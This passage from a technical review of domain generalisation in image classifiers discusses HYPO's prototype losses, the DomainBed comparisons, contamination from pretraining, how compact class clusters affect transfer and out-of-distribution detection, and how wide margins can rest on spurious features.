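The pull term doesn't use domain labels. Painted and photographed dogs align because both move towards the same prototype. But this also makes the class more compact within each domain, so an accuracy gain from HYPO could come from either the alignment or the compactness.

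Bai and colleagues prove that a high average cosine between embeddings and their prototypes limits variation. If the average is at least 1 − ε, with C classes and E training domains, the limit is 10(CEε)^(1/3), plus terms for the finite sample and the flexibility of the network. They measured an ε of 0.06 on PACS, which has seven classes and three training domains per test. The limit is then at least 10.8, which guarantees nothing because two distributions of a coordinate between −1 and 1 can be at most 2 apart.

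The measurement is more encouraging than the theorem. An average cosine of 0.94 corresponds to a root-mean-square distance of about 0.35 from the prototype. That is less than half the distance from each prototype to its nearest boundary, which is 0.76 if seven prototypes are spread out evenly.

The two theories also measure variation differently. Bai and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average displacement that turns one distribution into the other, while the bound of Ye and colleagues uses total variation. Two tiny clusters that lie a thousandth apart without overlapping have a Wasserstein distance of about 0.001 and a total variation distance of 1. Pulling embeddings towards a prototype makes the Wasserstein distance small but not necessarily the total variation, so the two results don't combine into a guarantee. The Wasserstein distance suits the pairing bound from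 margin theory better, since that bound compares the average displacement with the margin.

### HYPO's results

The table gives accuracy in percent on the unseen domains or corruptions. Ordinary training here means minimising cross-entropy on all training images together. Terra Incognita consists of wildlife photographs from cameras at four locations.

| Test | Ordinary training | HYPO | Best other method compared |
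|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 | 88.0 | 86.9 |
| Office-Home | 67.6 | 71.7 | 70.1 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.2 | 79.0 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 51.7 | 50.6 |
| CIFAR-10-C, Gaussian noise | 78.09 | 85.21 | 81.61 |
| CIFAR-10-C, average of 19 corruptions | 88.32 | 90.56 | – |

On PACS, HYPO improved accuracy most on sketches, from 79.3% to 84.5%. On CIFAR-10-C, it helped most where ordinary training did badly. It raised accuracy from 57.0% to 63.7% under glass blur, but only from 94.85% to 94.90% under defocus blur.

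Aligning classes across domains can't explain the CIFAR-10-C gains, because those networks were trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images and had no second domain to align. The gains might come from greater compactness or separation, or they might come from some other difference in training.

Bai and colleagues also tested the method on PACS with parts removed or replaced. The full method's accuracy was 88.0%, with a standard error of 0.4 points. Accuracy fell to 87.2% without the push term, to 87.6% without the extra same-domain terms, and to 86.7% when prototypes learned by gradient descent replaced the moving averages. Given the standard error, the two smaller drops could be partly noise. The denominator of the pull term still moves embeddings away from the other classes' prototypes, so removing the push term doesn't test compactness alone.

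To check whether HYPO aligned each class across domains, Bai and colleagues measured a smoothed Wasserstein distance between the class's embeddings in every pair of training domains. The distance was clearly lower for HYPO than for ordinary training. They didn't report it for the unseen domain, which is the one that matters for the argument. The evidence for alignment in that domain, and for separation between classes in general, is a two-dimensional plot. HYPO's classes look better aligned and further apart in the plot, but such plots can distort distances.

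Other methods that compare images across domains had mixed results. SelfReg, which adds a contrastive penalty to ordinary training, reached 85.6% accuracy on PACS, almost the same as ordinary training alone. PCL, which compares images with a learned stand-in for each class, reached 86.3%. Combining PCL with SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps, raised accuracy to 88.7%. HYPO with SWAD reached 89.0%.

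SWAD has no term that rewards compact or aligned classes, yet on its own it beat ordinary training by 3.0 points on Office-Home, 1.6 on VLCS and 3.9 on Terra Incognita. HYPO's gains on the same datasets were 4.1, 0.7 and 5.6 points. Gains of this size are therefore possible without targeting class clusters.

### DomainBed

A new method can look better than ordinary training because its inventors tuned it more carefully. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested for this with DomainBed, a common set-up for nine methods and seven datasets. They gave every method the same networks and data augmentation, tried 20 random settings for each, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

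Four of the methods align embeddings across domains. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of the embeddings, and MMD and DANN match their whole distribution. C-DANN is closest to this section's argument because it matches the distribution of each class separately. The table gives percent accuracy on unseen domains.

| Method | PACS | Average of seven datasets | Average, settings chosen on the test domain |
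|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.7 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 86.0 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 85.0 | 66.8 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 84.6 | 66.4 | 68.2 |
| C-DANN | 82.8 | 66.1 | 68.7 |

No method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average, and C-DANN was slightly worse. Ordinary training also outperformed the best results previously published for four of the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that their larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning were responsible. They say the same changes might also improve other methods.

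Another explanation, from Ye and colleagues, is that choosing settings by validation accuracy on the training domains favours ordinary training, which optimises performance on those same domains. This may be part of the reason, but the last column of the table shows that C-DANN still had no advantage when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings with labelled data from the test domain. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) proposes instead that adding an alignment penalty raises the ordinary training loss, which hurts accuracy in both the training domains and new ones.

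DomainBed doesn't report how well the classes were aligned, so C-DANN's result could mean that aligning classes doesn't help or that adversarial training aligns them poorly. HYPO, which uses a different technique, averaged 79.3% over PACS, Office-Home and VLCS, against 76.7% for ordinary training. This gain is larger than any in DomainBed and is some evidence for the second explanation.

That comparison comes from the paper that introduced HYPO, however. The paper chose between networks using validation images from the training domains, but its default rate for updating the prototypes is also the one that scored best on the unseen PACS domains. Yu (2024) warns in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that information from the test data can leak into the results even under DomainBed's rules, and recommends testing each trained network on several unseen domains.

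### Newer comparisons

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that later studies also found ordinary training hard to beat on the *WILDS* benchmark and in federated learning, where training data stay on separate devices or servers. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, extended the test to classifiers that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks and concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal improvements.

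Their detailed results vary more than this suggests. SimMMDG uses a supervised contrastive loss to find features that stay the same across domains, and JAT uses adversarial training to make domains indistinguishable. The table gives accuracy in percent. The two action-recognition rows use video, sound and optical flow (a record of movement between frames).

| Task | Ordinary training | SimMMDG | JAT | Trained on the target domain |
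|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions | 63.0 | 68.1 | 65.9 | 74.5 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures | 67.9 | 69.4 | 69.9 | 91.7 |
| Motor faults | 69.9 | 73.8 | 70.9 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment | 65.6 | 64.7 | 66.1 | 75.2 |

SimMMDG gained a sizable five points on kitchen actions, but it did worse than ordinary training on sentiment. It also trains the network to translate between kinds of input, so its gains may not come from the contrastive loss. All three methods still scored far below networks trained on the target domain.

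### Contamination from pretraining

Most recent methods start from an encoder pretrained on a huge collection of images, which may include images from the supposedly unseen domain. The usual choice is CLIP, which is trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images to give each image and its caption similar embeddings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested how much this overlap matters by training CLIP on natural images only. The resulting network was as robust on natural images as one trained on a larger, mixed collection, but significantly less robust on renditions, such as drawings. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to renditions therefore came from training on renditions.

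In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) measured the cosine similarity between each test image's embedding and CLIP's embedding of its class name, then trained the network further on the source domains. Accuracy on unseen domains was close to zero for some images with a low initial similarity and nearly perfect for those with a high one. Every method they tested did poorly on the low-similarity images, and recent methods did no better than older ones.

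The class name's embedding acts much like one of HYPO's prototypes, a single point shared by all domains. The finding fits the view that images close to such a point are classified correctly in any domain. But computing the cosine requires each test image's true label, so a high value partly reflects CLIP's existing ability to recognise the image. The images were also already close to their class names' embeddings before the training that was supposed to bring them closer.

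HYPO's networks for PACS, Office-Home, VLCS and Terra Incognita started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so photographs weren't a new domain for them even when Bai and colleagues held out PACS's photographs. Pretraining can't explain the CIFAR-10 networks' gain under Gaussian noise, because those networks were trained from scratch.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that after further training on ImageNet, CLIP does worse on datasets that differ more from ImageNet. As a remedy, it proposes nearly the opposite of alignment, training the encoder to represent the domain more clearly and the classifier to keep its decisions independent of that information.

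## The objection that compact clusters discard useful information

Differences between images of the same class count as a nuisance in all the arguments from margins, clusters and alignment. Differences among cats do get in the way of telling cats from dogs, but they are useful for identifying what kind of cat a photograph shows.

In the earlier example, suppose the cat at (4, 3) and the dog at (4, −3) have long hair, and the cat at (3, 4) and the dog at (3, −4) have short hair. The horizontal axis separates cats from dogs, and a vertical line at 3.5 separates long hair from short. If the encoder collapses each class onto its mean, both cats lie at (3.5, 3.5) and both dogs at (3.5, −3.5). The smallest embedding margin rises from 3 to 3.5, which helps the cat-and-dog classifier. But no new head can recover hair length, however many labelled examples it is trained on, because long-haired and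 short-haired cats now have the same embedding.

Real encoders don't completely remove the differences within each class. If the encoder only shrinks them to a hundredth of their size, the cats lie at (3.505, 3.495) and (3.495, 3.505), and a head with weights a hundred times as large can still tell them apart. So compactness might destroy information or only shrink the differences that carry it. To measure how much information a head can still use, researchers freeze the encoder and train a new linear head, often called a linear probe, on its embeddings.

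### Nine losses compared

The objection's best evidence comes from Kornblith and colleagues, who trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine losses, eight networks for each. Ordinary softmax cross-entropy was the baseline. The alternatives work as follows:

- Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the true class from 1 to about 0.9 and spreads the remainder over the other classes.
- Dropout sets randomly chosen coordinates of the embedding to zero during training.
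- A head penalty discourages large weights in the head, and a score penalty discourages large class scores.
- Score normalisation scales the list of class scores to a fixed length, as the cosine softmax does with embeddings and weight vectors.
- Sigmoid cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision.
- Squared error penalises the squared difference between each score and a target value.

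They then froze each encoder and trained new linear heads on eight other datasets. The table lists the losses in order of the separation index R², with accuracy in percent for three of those datasets. The last column gives the average accuracy over all eight when the whole network continues training on the new data.

| Loss | ImageNet | R² | Food | Cars | Pets | Average, whole network retrained |
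|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 92.0 | 86.2 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9 | 0.427 | 73.4 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 86.3 |
| Dropout | 77.5 | 0.461 | 72.6 | 54.7 | 92.6 | 86.4 |
| Score normalisation | 77.8 | 0.517 | 66.3 | 45.4 | 92.0 | 85.2 |
| Head penalty | 77.7 | 0.572 | 70.6 | 50.3 | 92.4 | 86.4 |
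| Score penalty | 77.7 | 0.601 | 68.1 | 48.3 | 92.3 | 86.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.1 | 85.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 | 85.6 |

R² here is the share of the embeddings' total variance that lies between classes, measured after scaling all embeddings to length 1. Softmax cross-entropy leaves about 65% of the variance within classes, and squared error leaves about 15%. The rank correlation between R² and average accuracy with a new linear head is −0.93.

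The pattern also appears with another kind of head and another network. On cars, the accuracy of a k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which labels each image by a vote among the closest training embeddings, fell from 28.9% with softmax embeddings to 9.1% with squared-error ones. With Inception v3, another convolutional network, a linear head's accuracy fell from 64.4% to 18.8%. Softmax embeddings generally gave the best results even on chest X-rays, which look very different from ImageNet photographs.

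Uniform shrinkage that left the information intact probably can't explain drops this large. Kornblith and colleagues tried 45 regularisation strengths for each new head, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁵, and kept the best. If shrinkage had been the only problem, a head could have compensated with very large weights.

### The temperature experiment

The nine losses differ in many ways besides how compact they make the classes. A second experiment varied only the temperature τ of the cosine softmax, which sets how long the loss keeps tightening the classes. The last column of the table below averages the published results for the eight datasets.

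| τ | ImageNet | R² | Cars | Average of eight new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9 | 0.236 | 62.9 | 76.0 |
| 0.02 | 77.0 | 0.358 | 58.5 | 74.9 |
| 0.04 | 77.6 | 0.562 | 45.1 | 69.7 |
| 0.06 | 77.5 | 0.693 | 33.3 | 64.2 |
| 0.08 | 77.6 | 0.770 | 25.7 | 58.9 |

From τ = 0.04 upwards, ImageNet accuracy stays level while R² rises and average accuracy on the new datasets falls by almost 11 points. The extra compactness lowers accuracy on new classes without raising it on the original ones. This also rules out the idea that transfer suffers simply because a network has become better at ImageNet.

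Accuracy can also rise without more compact clusters. AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen image alterations, raised the softmax networks' ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.7% and left R² almost unchanged, at 0.353.

### New classes or new heads?

A transfer test changes both the classes and the head. To isolate the effect of changing the head, Kornblith and colleagues kept the original thousand classes and trained new heads on 40,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, then tested them on the other 10,000. The ranking from the transfer tests reversed, with softmax embeddings doing worst and embeddings with higher separation doing substantially better. They conclude that a highly separated encoder has overfitted to its training classes rather than to its training images.

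The pets dataset fits this explanation. Of its 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes. Translating an ImageNet classifier's predictions into breeds gives 71.2% accuracy, compared with 4.0% for the same method on cars. Pets is also the only dataset where slightly more separation than softmax produces consistently gave slightly better results.

How much compactness harms performance on a new task therefore depends on how far that task cuts across the old classes. Kornblith and colleagues suggest that pretraining on larger datasets with richer sets of labels could reduce the harm, because the labels would already capture more of the distinctions that matter later. They also cite conflicting results from few-shot learning, where a classifier has only a few images of each new class. Goldblum and colleagues improved accuracy with a regulariser that increases class separation, whereas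 Liu and colleagues improved it with a loss that reduces separation.

### Where in the network the information goes

Retraining the whole network removes most of the difference in accuracy. On cars, the squared-error networks rose from 15.3% with a frozen encoder to 91.4% with full retraining, and the softmax networks rose from 60.3% to 91.3%. A gap remained on SUN397, a dataset of scenes, where cosine softmax reached 56.9% and ordinary softmax reached 63.4%.

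This recovery alone doesn't prove that the information survived in the network, because the encoder could have relearned it from the 8,144 training images of cars. But Kornblith and colleagues also compared the networks' internal representations, using an index that is unaffected by rotating or rescaling them. The choice of loss made little difference until about the thirteenth of ResNet-50's sixteen blocks. So the compression that hurts transfer seems to happen in the last few layers, which retraining also changes most.

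In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) studied this compression by attaching a linear probe to every layer of several trained networks. They looked for the first layer whose probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. In a 19-layer VGG trained on CIFAR-10, this was layer 7. In a 34-layer ResNet, it was layer 20 for CIFAR-10 and layer 29 for CIFAR-100. They call the layers before this point the extractor and the layers after it the tunnel.

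Accuracy on the training classes hardly changes inside the tunnel, but in the VGG each class contracts towards its mean and the class means move apart. The number of directions whose variance is at least a thousandth of the largest drops to roughly the number of classes. When Masarczyk and colleagues trained probes on the same frozen layers to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100, accuracy usually peaked just before the tunnel and fell inside it.

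They also measured the loss in another experiment. They trained a VGG on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. Next they combined the extractor from the second round with the tunnel from the first, and retrained the head on the first five classes. Accuracy was 56.1% with the tunnel and 74.4% with the head attached directly to the extractor, so the tunnel lowered accuracy by about 18 points. Swapping the two rounds' tunnels changed accuracy by little more than a point at most, which suggests that a tunnel compresses whatever the extractor outputs.

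Adding layers to a plain fully connected network lengthened the tunnel without changing the extractor, which fits the theory that deeper networks collapse further. Networks trained on fewer classes also had longer tunnels. The number of training images had much less effect.

In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) object that this evidence comes only from 32 × 32 pixel images, includes no vision transformers and does not control for data augmentation. When they trained the same 17-layer VGG design at two resolutions, the tunnel covered layers 9 to 16 with 32 × 32 images but only layers 13 to 16 with 224 × 224 images. The effect persisted at the higher resolution, but the small images probably exaggerate it.

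Masarczyk and colleagues recommend using the representation at the tunnel's entrance when the data distribution shifts. Their evidence supports this only for new classes, because they trained each probe on labelled images of those classes.

### Collapse, transfer and the detection of unfamiliar images

Compression also has a benefit that accuracy doesn't measure. A classifier trained on cats and dogs will label a photograph of a lorry as one or the other unless a detector rejects the image first. Tight clusters should make unfamiliar images easier to detect, because they leave empty space around each class where such images can fall.

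Harun, Gallardo and Kanan tested both effects in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*. Their detector takes the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the class scores and rejects an image when the result is low, which happens when no class has a high score. They set the threshold so that 95% of images from the training classes pass. The detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that also pass.

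One study measured collapse at various layers of a single 17-layer VGG trained on a hundred ImageNet classes, and compared it with the errors on four other datasets. Stronger collapse correlated with better detection (0.77) and with worse "generalization" (−0.60), which here means transfer to new classes. One of the study's eight test datasets consists of artistic renditions of ImageNet objects and may share some classes with the training set, but the study trained a new probe for it, as it did for the others.

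Both correlations compare layers within a single network, so depth varies along with collapse. Early and late layers also differ in many other ways, including the complexity of the features they compute, and any of these differences could affect transfer. Changing the collapse of a single layer is more informative. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) reports that Hui and colleagues did this by varying training time and found that longer training can make last-layer embeddings worse for transfer.

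Harun, Gallardo and Kanan instead added a spreading term to the loss. With all embeddings scaled to length 1, and N images in a training batch, it is

L_spread = −(1/N) Σ_n log ( min over i ≠ n of ‖z_n − z_i‖ )

The term grows without limit as two embeddings in the batch approach each other, so it prevents complete collapse. They also replaced batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using statistics of the whole batch, with group normalisation, which computes statistics for each image separately. The table shows the results for the VGG encoder when they undid one choice at a time. A lower NC1 index means stronger collapse, and the error is the average for new probes on eight datasets.

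| VGG encoder | NC1 index | Transfer error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, trained with cross-entropy | 2.18 | 41.9 |
| Without the spreading term | 1.31 | 44.6 |
| Batch normalisation instead of group normalisation | 1.40 | 52.0 |
| Squared error instead of cross-entropy | 2.27 | 59.6 |

Removing the spreading term is the cleanest test of the objection. It strengthened collapse and raised the transfer error by 2.7 points, which is consistent with the objection. But the errors of the second and third encoders differ by more than 7 points, and those of the first and fourth by almost 18, although the encoders in each pair are about equally collapsed. In this network, collapse seems to account for only a small part of the differences in transfer.

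The fourth row also complicates the result of Kornblith and colleagues. In a different network, squared error again produced embeddings that transferred badly, but these were no more compact than the cross-entropy embeddings by the NC1 index, so something other than compactness must explain the poor transfer here. The temperature experiment is therefore better evidence against compactness than squared error's extreme position in the comparison of nine losses.

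Harun, Gallardo and Kanan added a two-layer projector between the encoder and the head to get good detection and good transfer from the same network. They set the projector's weights to the symmetric arrangement of neural collapse and kept them fixed during training. In the VGG, detection error was lower at the projector (65.1%, compared with 87.6% at the encoder), while transfer error was lower at the encoder (41.9%, compared with 66.4% at the projector). A small vision transformer showed the same trade-off, with detection errors of 83.2% at the projector and 90.9% at the encoder.

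However, more collapse does not always mean better detection. A standard VGG without any of these changes had an NC1 index of 0.77, so it was considerably more collapsed than the full method's encoder, but its detection error was higher, at 94.9%.

The choice of scoring rule may matter as much as the collapse. In a comparison of many detectors, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that rules based on class means and decision boundaries do better when the embedding is more collapsed, while rules based on gradients or on the overall shape of the data do better when it is less collapsed. They used VGG-13 networks to fit a predictor that recommends detectors from eight measurements of collapse, then applied it to ResNet-18. Compared with the strongest single detector, the best detector on the predictor's shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the best available detector by 55% to 80%. A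 result from one detector, such as the 0.77, may therefore not hold for others.

Good detection is also different from good classification under shift. A detector can stop a classifier from labelling an image of a lorry, but it cannot correct a wrong label on a blurred image of a cat.

### The same networks under same-class shift

In an appendix, Kornblith and colleagues did test frozen classifiers on shifted images of the classes they were trained on. These tests bear more directly on the belief about stability than the paper's main result does. The researchers kept the original heads of the networks they compared and used several versions of the ImageNet test. The error on corrupted images is relative to AlexNet's, which is set to 100, so lower is better. The other two columns give percent accuracy on sketches and on renditions, such as paintings.

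| Loss | R² | Corruption error (ImageNet-C) | Sketches | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 0.349 | 75.9 | 21.8 | 36.8 |
| Label smoothing | 0.420 | 75.2 | 22.5 | 37.8 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 0.427 | 74.6 | 22.6 | 36.6 |
| Dropout | 0.461 | 74.5 | 23.0 | 37.2 |
| Score normalisation | 0.517 | 73.2 | 23.7 | 39.2 |
| Head penalty | 0.572 | 74.1 | 23.1 | 37.7 |
| Score penalty | 0.601 | 74.3 | 22.8 | 38.1 |
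| Cosine softmax | 0.641 | 72.5 | 24.8 | 38.7 |
| Squared error | 0.845 | 74.6 | 22.4 | 36.3 |

Softmax cross-entropy produces the best embeddings for new classes, but it is the worst of the nine losses on corruptions and sketches. Compared with it, cosine softmax lowers accuracy on cars with a new head by 23.6 points, but raises accuracy on sketches by 3.0 points and lowers the corruption error by 3.4. The losses that hurt transfer mostly help under same-class shift, but these gains are much smaller than the drops in transfer accuracy.

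The rank correlations given here are calculated from the table and are not reported by Kornblith and colleagues. The correlation between R² and robustness to corruption is 0.64, rising to 0.90 when squared error is excluded. For sketches it rises from 0.42 to 0.83, and for renditions from 0.15 to 0.64. Squared error has by far the most separated classes, but its robustness to corruption is only middling and it does worst of all on renditions. One outlier isn't enough to tell whether very high separation is harmful or squared error has some other defect, but it is a reason not to extrapolate the trend.

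The losses also differ in ImageNet accuracy, and a network that does better on clean images usually does better on corrupted ones. The same calculation gives a rank correlation of 0.67 between ImageNet accuracy and robustness to corruption, or 0.65 without squared error. Eight or nine losses are too few to establish whether accuracy or cluster compactness matters more.

Comparing losses with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy is more useful. Sigmoid cross-entropy and the cosine softmax both reach 77.9%, but the cosine softmax has greater class separation (an R² of 0.641 against 0.427) and does about two points better on each of the three shifts. Softmax cross-entropy and squared error reach 77.0% and 77.2%, and their R² values differ far more. Yet the loss with the higher R² does 1.3 points better on corruptions, 0.6 better on sketches and 0.5 worse on renditions. Greater separation can therefore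 accompany greater robustness at equal clean accuracy, but the difference in R² is a poor predictor of the size of the gain.

These networks therefore provide no evidence that discarding detail within classes makes a frozen classifier fragile when the appearance of its inputs changes. However, the test sets mainly alter appearance, and the lost detail could matter more when the mix of subgroups within a class changes. Kornblith and colleagues also did not measure how far the embeddings moved, so it is unclear whether the more separated networks resisted corruption because their margins were wider relative to that displacement.

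## The objection that wide margins can rest on spurious features

An embedding can keep every detail of an image and still support a fragile classifier, because the classifier's head determines how much each detail counts. Suppose the widest gap between the training classes lies along a spurious feature, one that correlates with the class in the training data but not after a shift. A head that relies on this feature has a wide margin on the training data but fails after the shift.

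### A worked example

Suppose a linear head without a bias separates waterbirds (class +1) from landbirds (class −1), and the embedding has three coordinates:

- The class cue is the bird's shape, 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds.
- The spurious cue is the background, 3 for water and −3 for land.
- The private noise is an accidental detail that occurs in only one training image.

Nearly all training images show waterbirds on water, at (1, 3, 0), or landbirds on land, at (−1, −3, 0). A single training image shows a waterbird on land and lies at (1, −3, 3). The maximum-margin head is the shortest weight vector that gives every training image a score of at least 1 in favour of its class:

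majority images: w_1 + 3w_2 ≥ 1
minority image: w_1 − 3w_2 + 3w_3 ≥ 1

The solution, w = (5, 3, 6)/14, makes both scores 1. Its length is about 0.60, so every training image lies 1/0.60 ≈ 1.67 from the boundary. A head that uses only the class cue, with weights (1, 0, 0), has a margin of 1.

A new photograph of a waterbird on land has a different accidental detail, in a coordinate to which neither head gives any weight. The maximum-margin head scores the photograph at (5 − 9)/14 = −4/14 and misclassifies it as a landbird. The class-cue head scores it at 1 and classifies it correctly. The maximum-margin head's weight of 6/14 on the noise coordinate helps it classify only one training image.

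The pairing bound from margin theory does not distinguish the two heads, because changing the background from water to land moves a waterbird from (1, 3, 0) to (1, −3, 0), a displacement of 6, which exceeds both margins. The whole move is parallel to the class-cue head's boundary, but about 2.15 of the 6 units run directly toward the maximum-margin head's boundary, more than its margin of 1.67.

This result depends on the private noise. If the minority training image lay at (1, −3, 0), the maximum-margin head would be (1, 0, 0), which gives the background no weight. Adding more minority images also reduces the head's reliance on the background, even if each image has noise in its own coordinate.

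| Minority training images | Weight on class cue | Weight on background | Margin | Score of a new waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1.67 | −0.29 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 1.30 | 0.18 |

A classifier that relies on the background needs a separate noise weight for each extra minority image, which increases its weight norm. The margin shrinks from row to row while the score of the new photograph improves.

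### Geometric and statistical skews

A toy example with hand-picked numbers doesn't show that real data have this shape. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, looked for the property of real data that produces the effect. Earlier explanations assumed that the reliable features were noisy or harder to learn than the spurious one. To exclude such causes, they studied only tasks that meet five conditions:

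- The reliable features determine the class perfectly in every domain.
- Their distribution is the same in every domain.
- Within a class, the spurious feature is independent of them.
- The spurious feature takes only two values in training, +B and −B.
- The classifier receives the reliable and spurious features as separate coordinates.

The noise-free version of the bird example meets all five, and its maximum-margin head ignores the background. It lacks a pattern that Nagarajan and colleagues observed in MNIST and CIFAR-10 after passing the images through random ReLU features. In that pattern, the weight vector needed to give every training image a score of at least 1 gets longer as the number of images grows. They assume this pattern holds and suspect it arises because larger samples contain rarer, harder images.

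Let w_all be the shortest weight vector that does this for all training images using only the reliable features, and w_min the shortest that does it for the minority alone. Because the minority is small, w_min is much shorter, a difference that Nagarajan and colleagues call a geometric skew. In the bird example, where the noise counts as a reliable feature, the lengths are 0.32 and 1. It is then cheaper to separate the majority by background and spend the reliable features on the minority than to use reliable features for everything. With B = 1 and κ = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖, the weight on the spurious feature satisfies

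1 − 2√κ ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/κ − 1

If κ is 1/16, the weight is at least 0.5, so reversing the background lowers a score by at least 1, the full score of the training images nearest the boundary. If κ is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11, so reversing the background lowers a score by at most 0.22.

In their MNIST experiment, strengthening the link between colour and class in training steadily lowered a maximum-margin classifier's accuracy on digits with reversed colours. They argue that the same geometry explains failures of deep networks, including one with no visible spurious correlation. In that case, they added a line to one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 image, regardless of class, and made it brighter in the test images, as a camera fault might. A ResNet's accuracy fell by about 27 points or more.

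The second mechanism, statistical skew, operates even where the maximum-margin classifier is sound. At the start of training, all images affect the weights about equally. If a share p of them have the background that goes with their class, the first step moves the background weight by (2p − 1)B for every unit it adds to the class cue's weight, which is 0.8 at p = 0.9 and B = 1. Later steps remove the excess very slowly because gradient descent approaches the maximum margin only logarithmically. After training time t, the ratio of the background's contribution to the score to that of the reliable features is at most of order ln(p/(1 − p))/ln t. The numerator is 0 at p = 0.5, 2.2 at p = 0.9 and 4.6 at p = 0.99.

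Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this effect by building a training set with equally many majority and minority images, then duplicating the majority images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies don't change the geometry of the data, so the maximum-margin classifier stays the same. Yet a fully connected network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 both became more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature. This happens because training stops before it reaches the maximum margin, so wide margins aren't always the cause of the vulnerability.

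### Memorised minorities

Larger networks can exploit more accidental details. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of network size using two datasets that are now widely used. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, which usually match the bird's habitat. CelebA contains celebrities' faces, and the task is to recognise blond hair, which correlates with being female in this dataset. Each combination of class and spurious feature forms a group, and the usual measure is the error on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues weighted the loss so that every group counted equally.

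On CelebA, the narrowest ResNet-10 had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% in testing. The widest networks made no training errors and had a lower average test error, but their worst-group test error exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, the worst-group test error was 26.6% for a linear classifier on 90 random features and at least 42.4% for classifiers large enough to fit every training image. The large models had memorised the minority images. Like the weight of 6/14 in the bird example, they fitted these images through details that don't recur in new ones.

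Sagawa and colleagues explain this with a linear model that has one class cue, one spurious cue and many noise coordinates. A head that uses the spurious cue has to memorise only the minority images, so its squared length grows with their number. If the class cue is noisy, a head that uses it has to memorise a fixed fraction of all training images. When the minority is small enough, the head that uses the spurious cue is shorter and so has the wider margin. They prove that the maximum-margin head can then misclassify at least two thirds of the worst group, while a head trained with the weighted loss and without the noise coordinates misclassifies less than a quarter.

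That proof requires extreme conditions. The minority must contain at least 100 images and the majority at least 2,000 times as many, or at least 200,000. The spurious cue must be nearly free of noise, and the class cue must be so noisy that using it alone gives an error of at least 16%. In simulations where the majority made up only 90% of the data, large models still had a worst-group error of about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When the groups were equal in size, large models did better than small ones.

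Discarding majority images is a better remedy than giving minority images more weight, because it changes the maximum-margin solution. Reweighting doesn't move any of the images, so a classifier that separates the data perfectly still converges to the same solution. A large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1%, ten points lower than the best small network trained on the full dataset, with about the same average error.

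### Classifiers that separate the data by any margin

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, extend the problem from maximum-margin classifiers to all classifiers that separate their training data with some positive margin. In their model, an input of class y = ±1 comes from a round Gaussian cloud centred at

y μ_c + y θ μ_s

The vector μ_c is the class cue, and the vector μ_s, orthogonal to μ_c, is the spurious cue. The number θ lies between −1 and 1 and differs between environments, such as hospitals. One training environment has θ = 1, and the other might have θ = 0, which means the spurious cue is absent. A classifier's robust error is its error in the environment where it performs worst, which may have θ = −1.

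Wald and colleagues prove that for any sample sizes above 65 there are versions of this problem in which three things hold, each with a probability of at least 99%:

- Some classifier separates the training data with a sizeable margin.
- Every learning rule whose classifier separates the data by the required margin has a robust error of at least 50%.
- A two-stage algorithm that gives up perfect separation has a robust error below any chosen target.

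In these problems, a classifier that uses only the class cue also separates the data. But the training data don't contain enough information to distinguish it from other separating classifiers with similar or larger margins.

Their proof also connects the size of the margin to the damage. With N_1 and N_2 images from the two environments, and cues of length r_c and r_s, a classifier's reliance on the spurious cue relative to the class cue is at least roughly

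r_s² N_1 γ / (r_c² √N_2)

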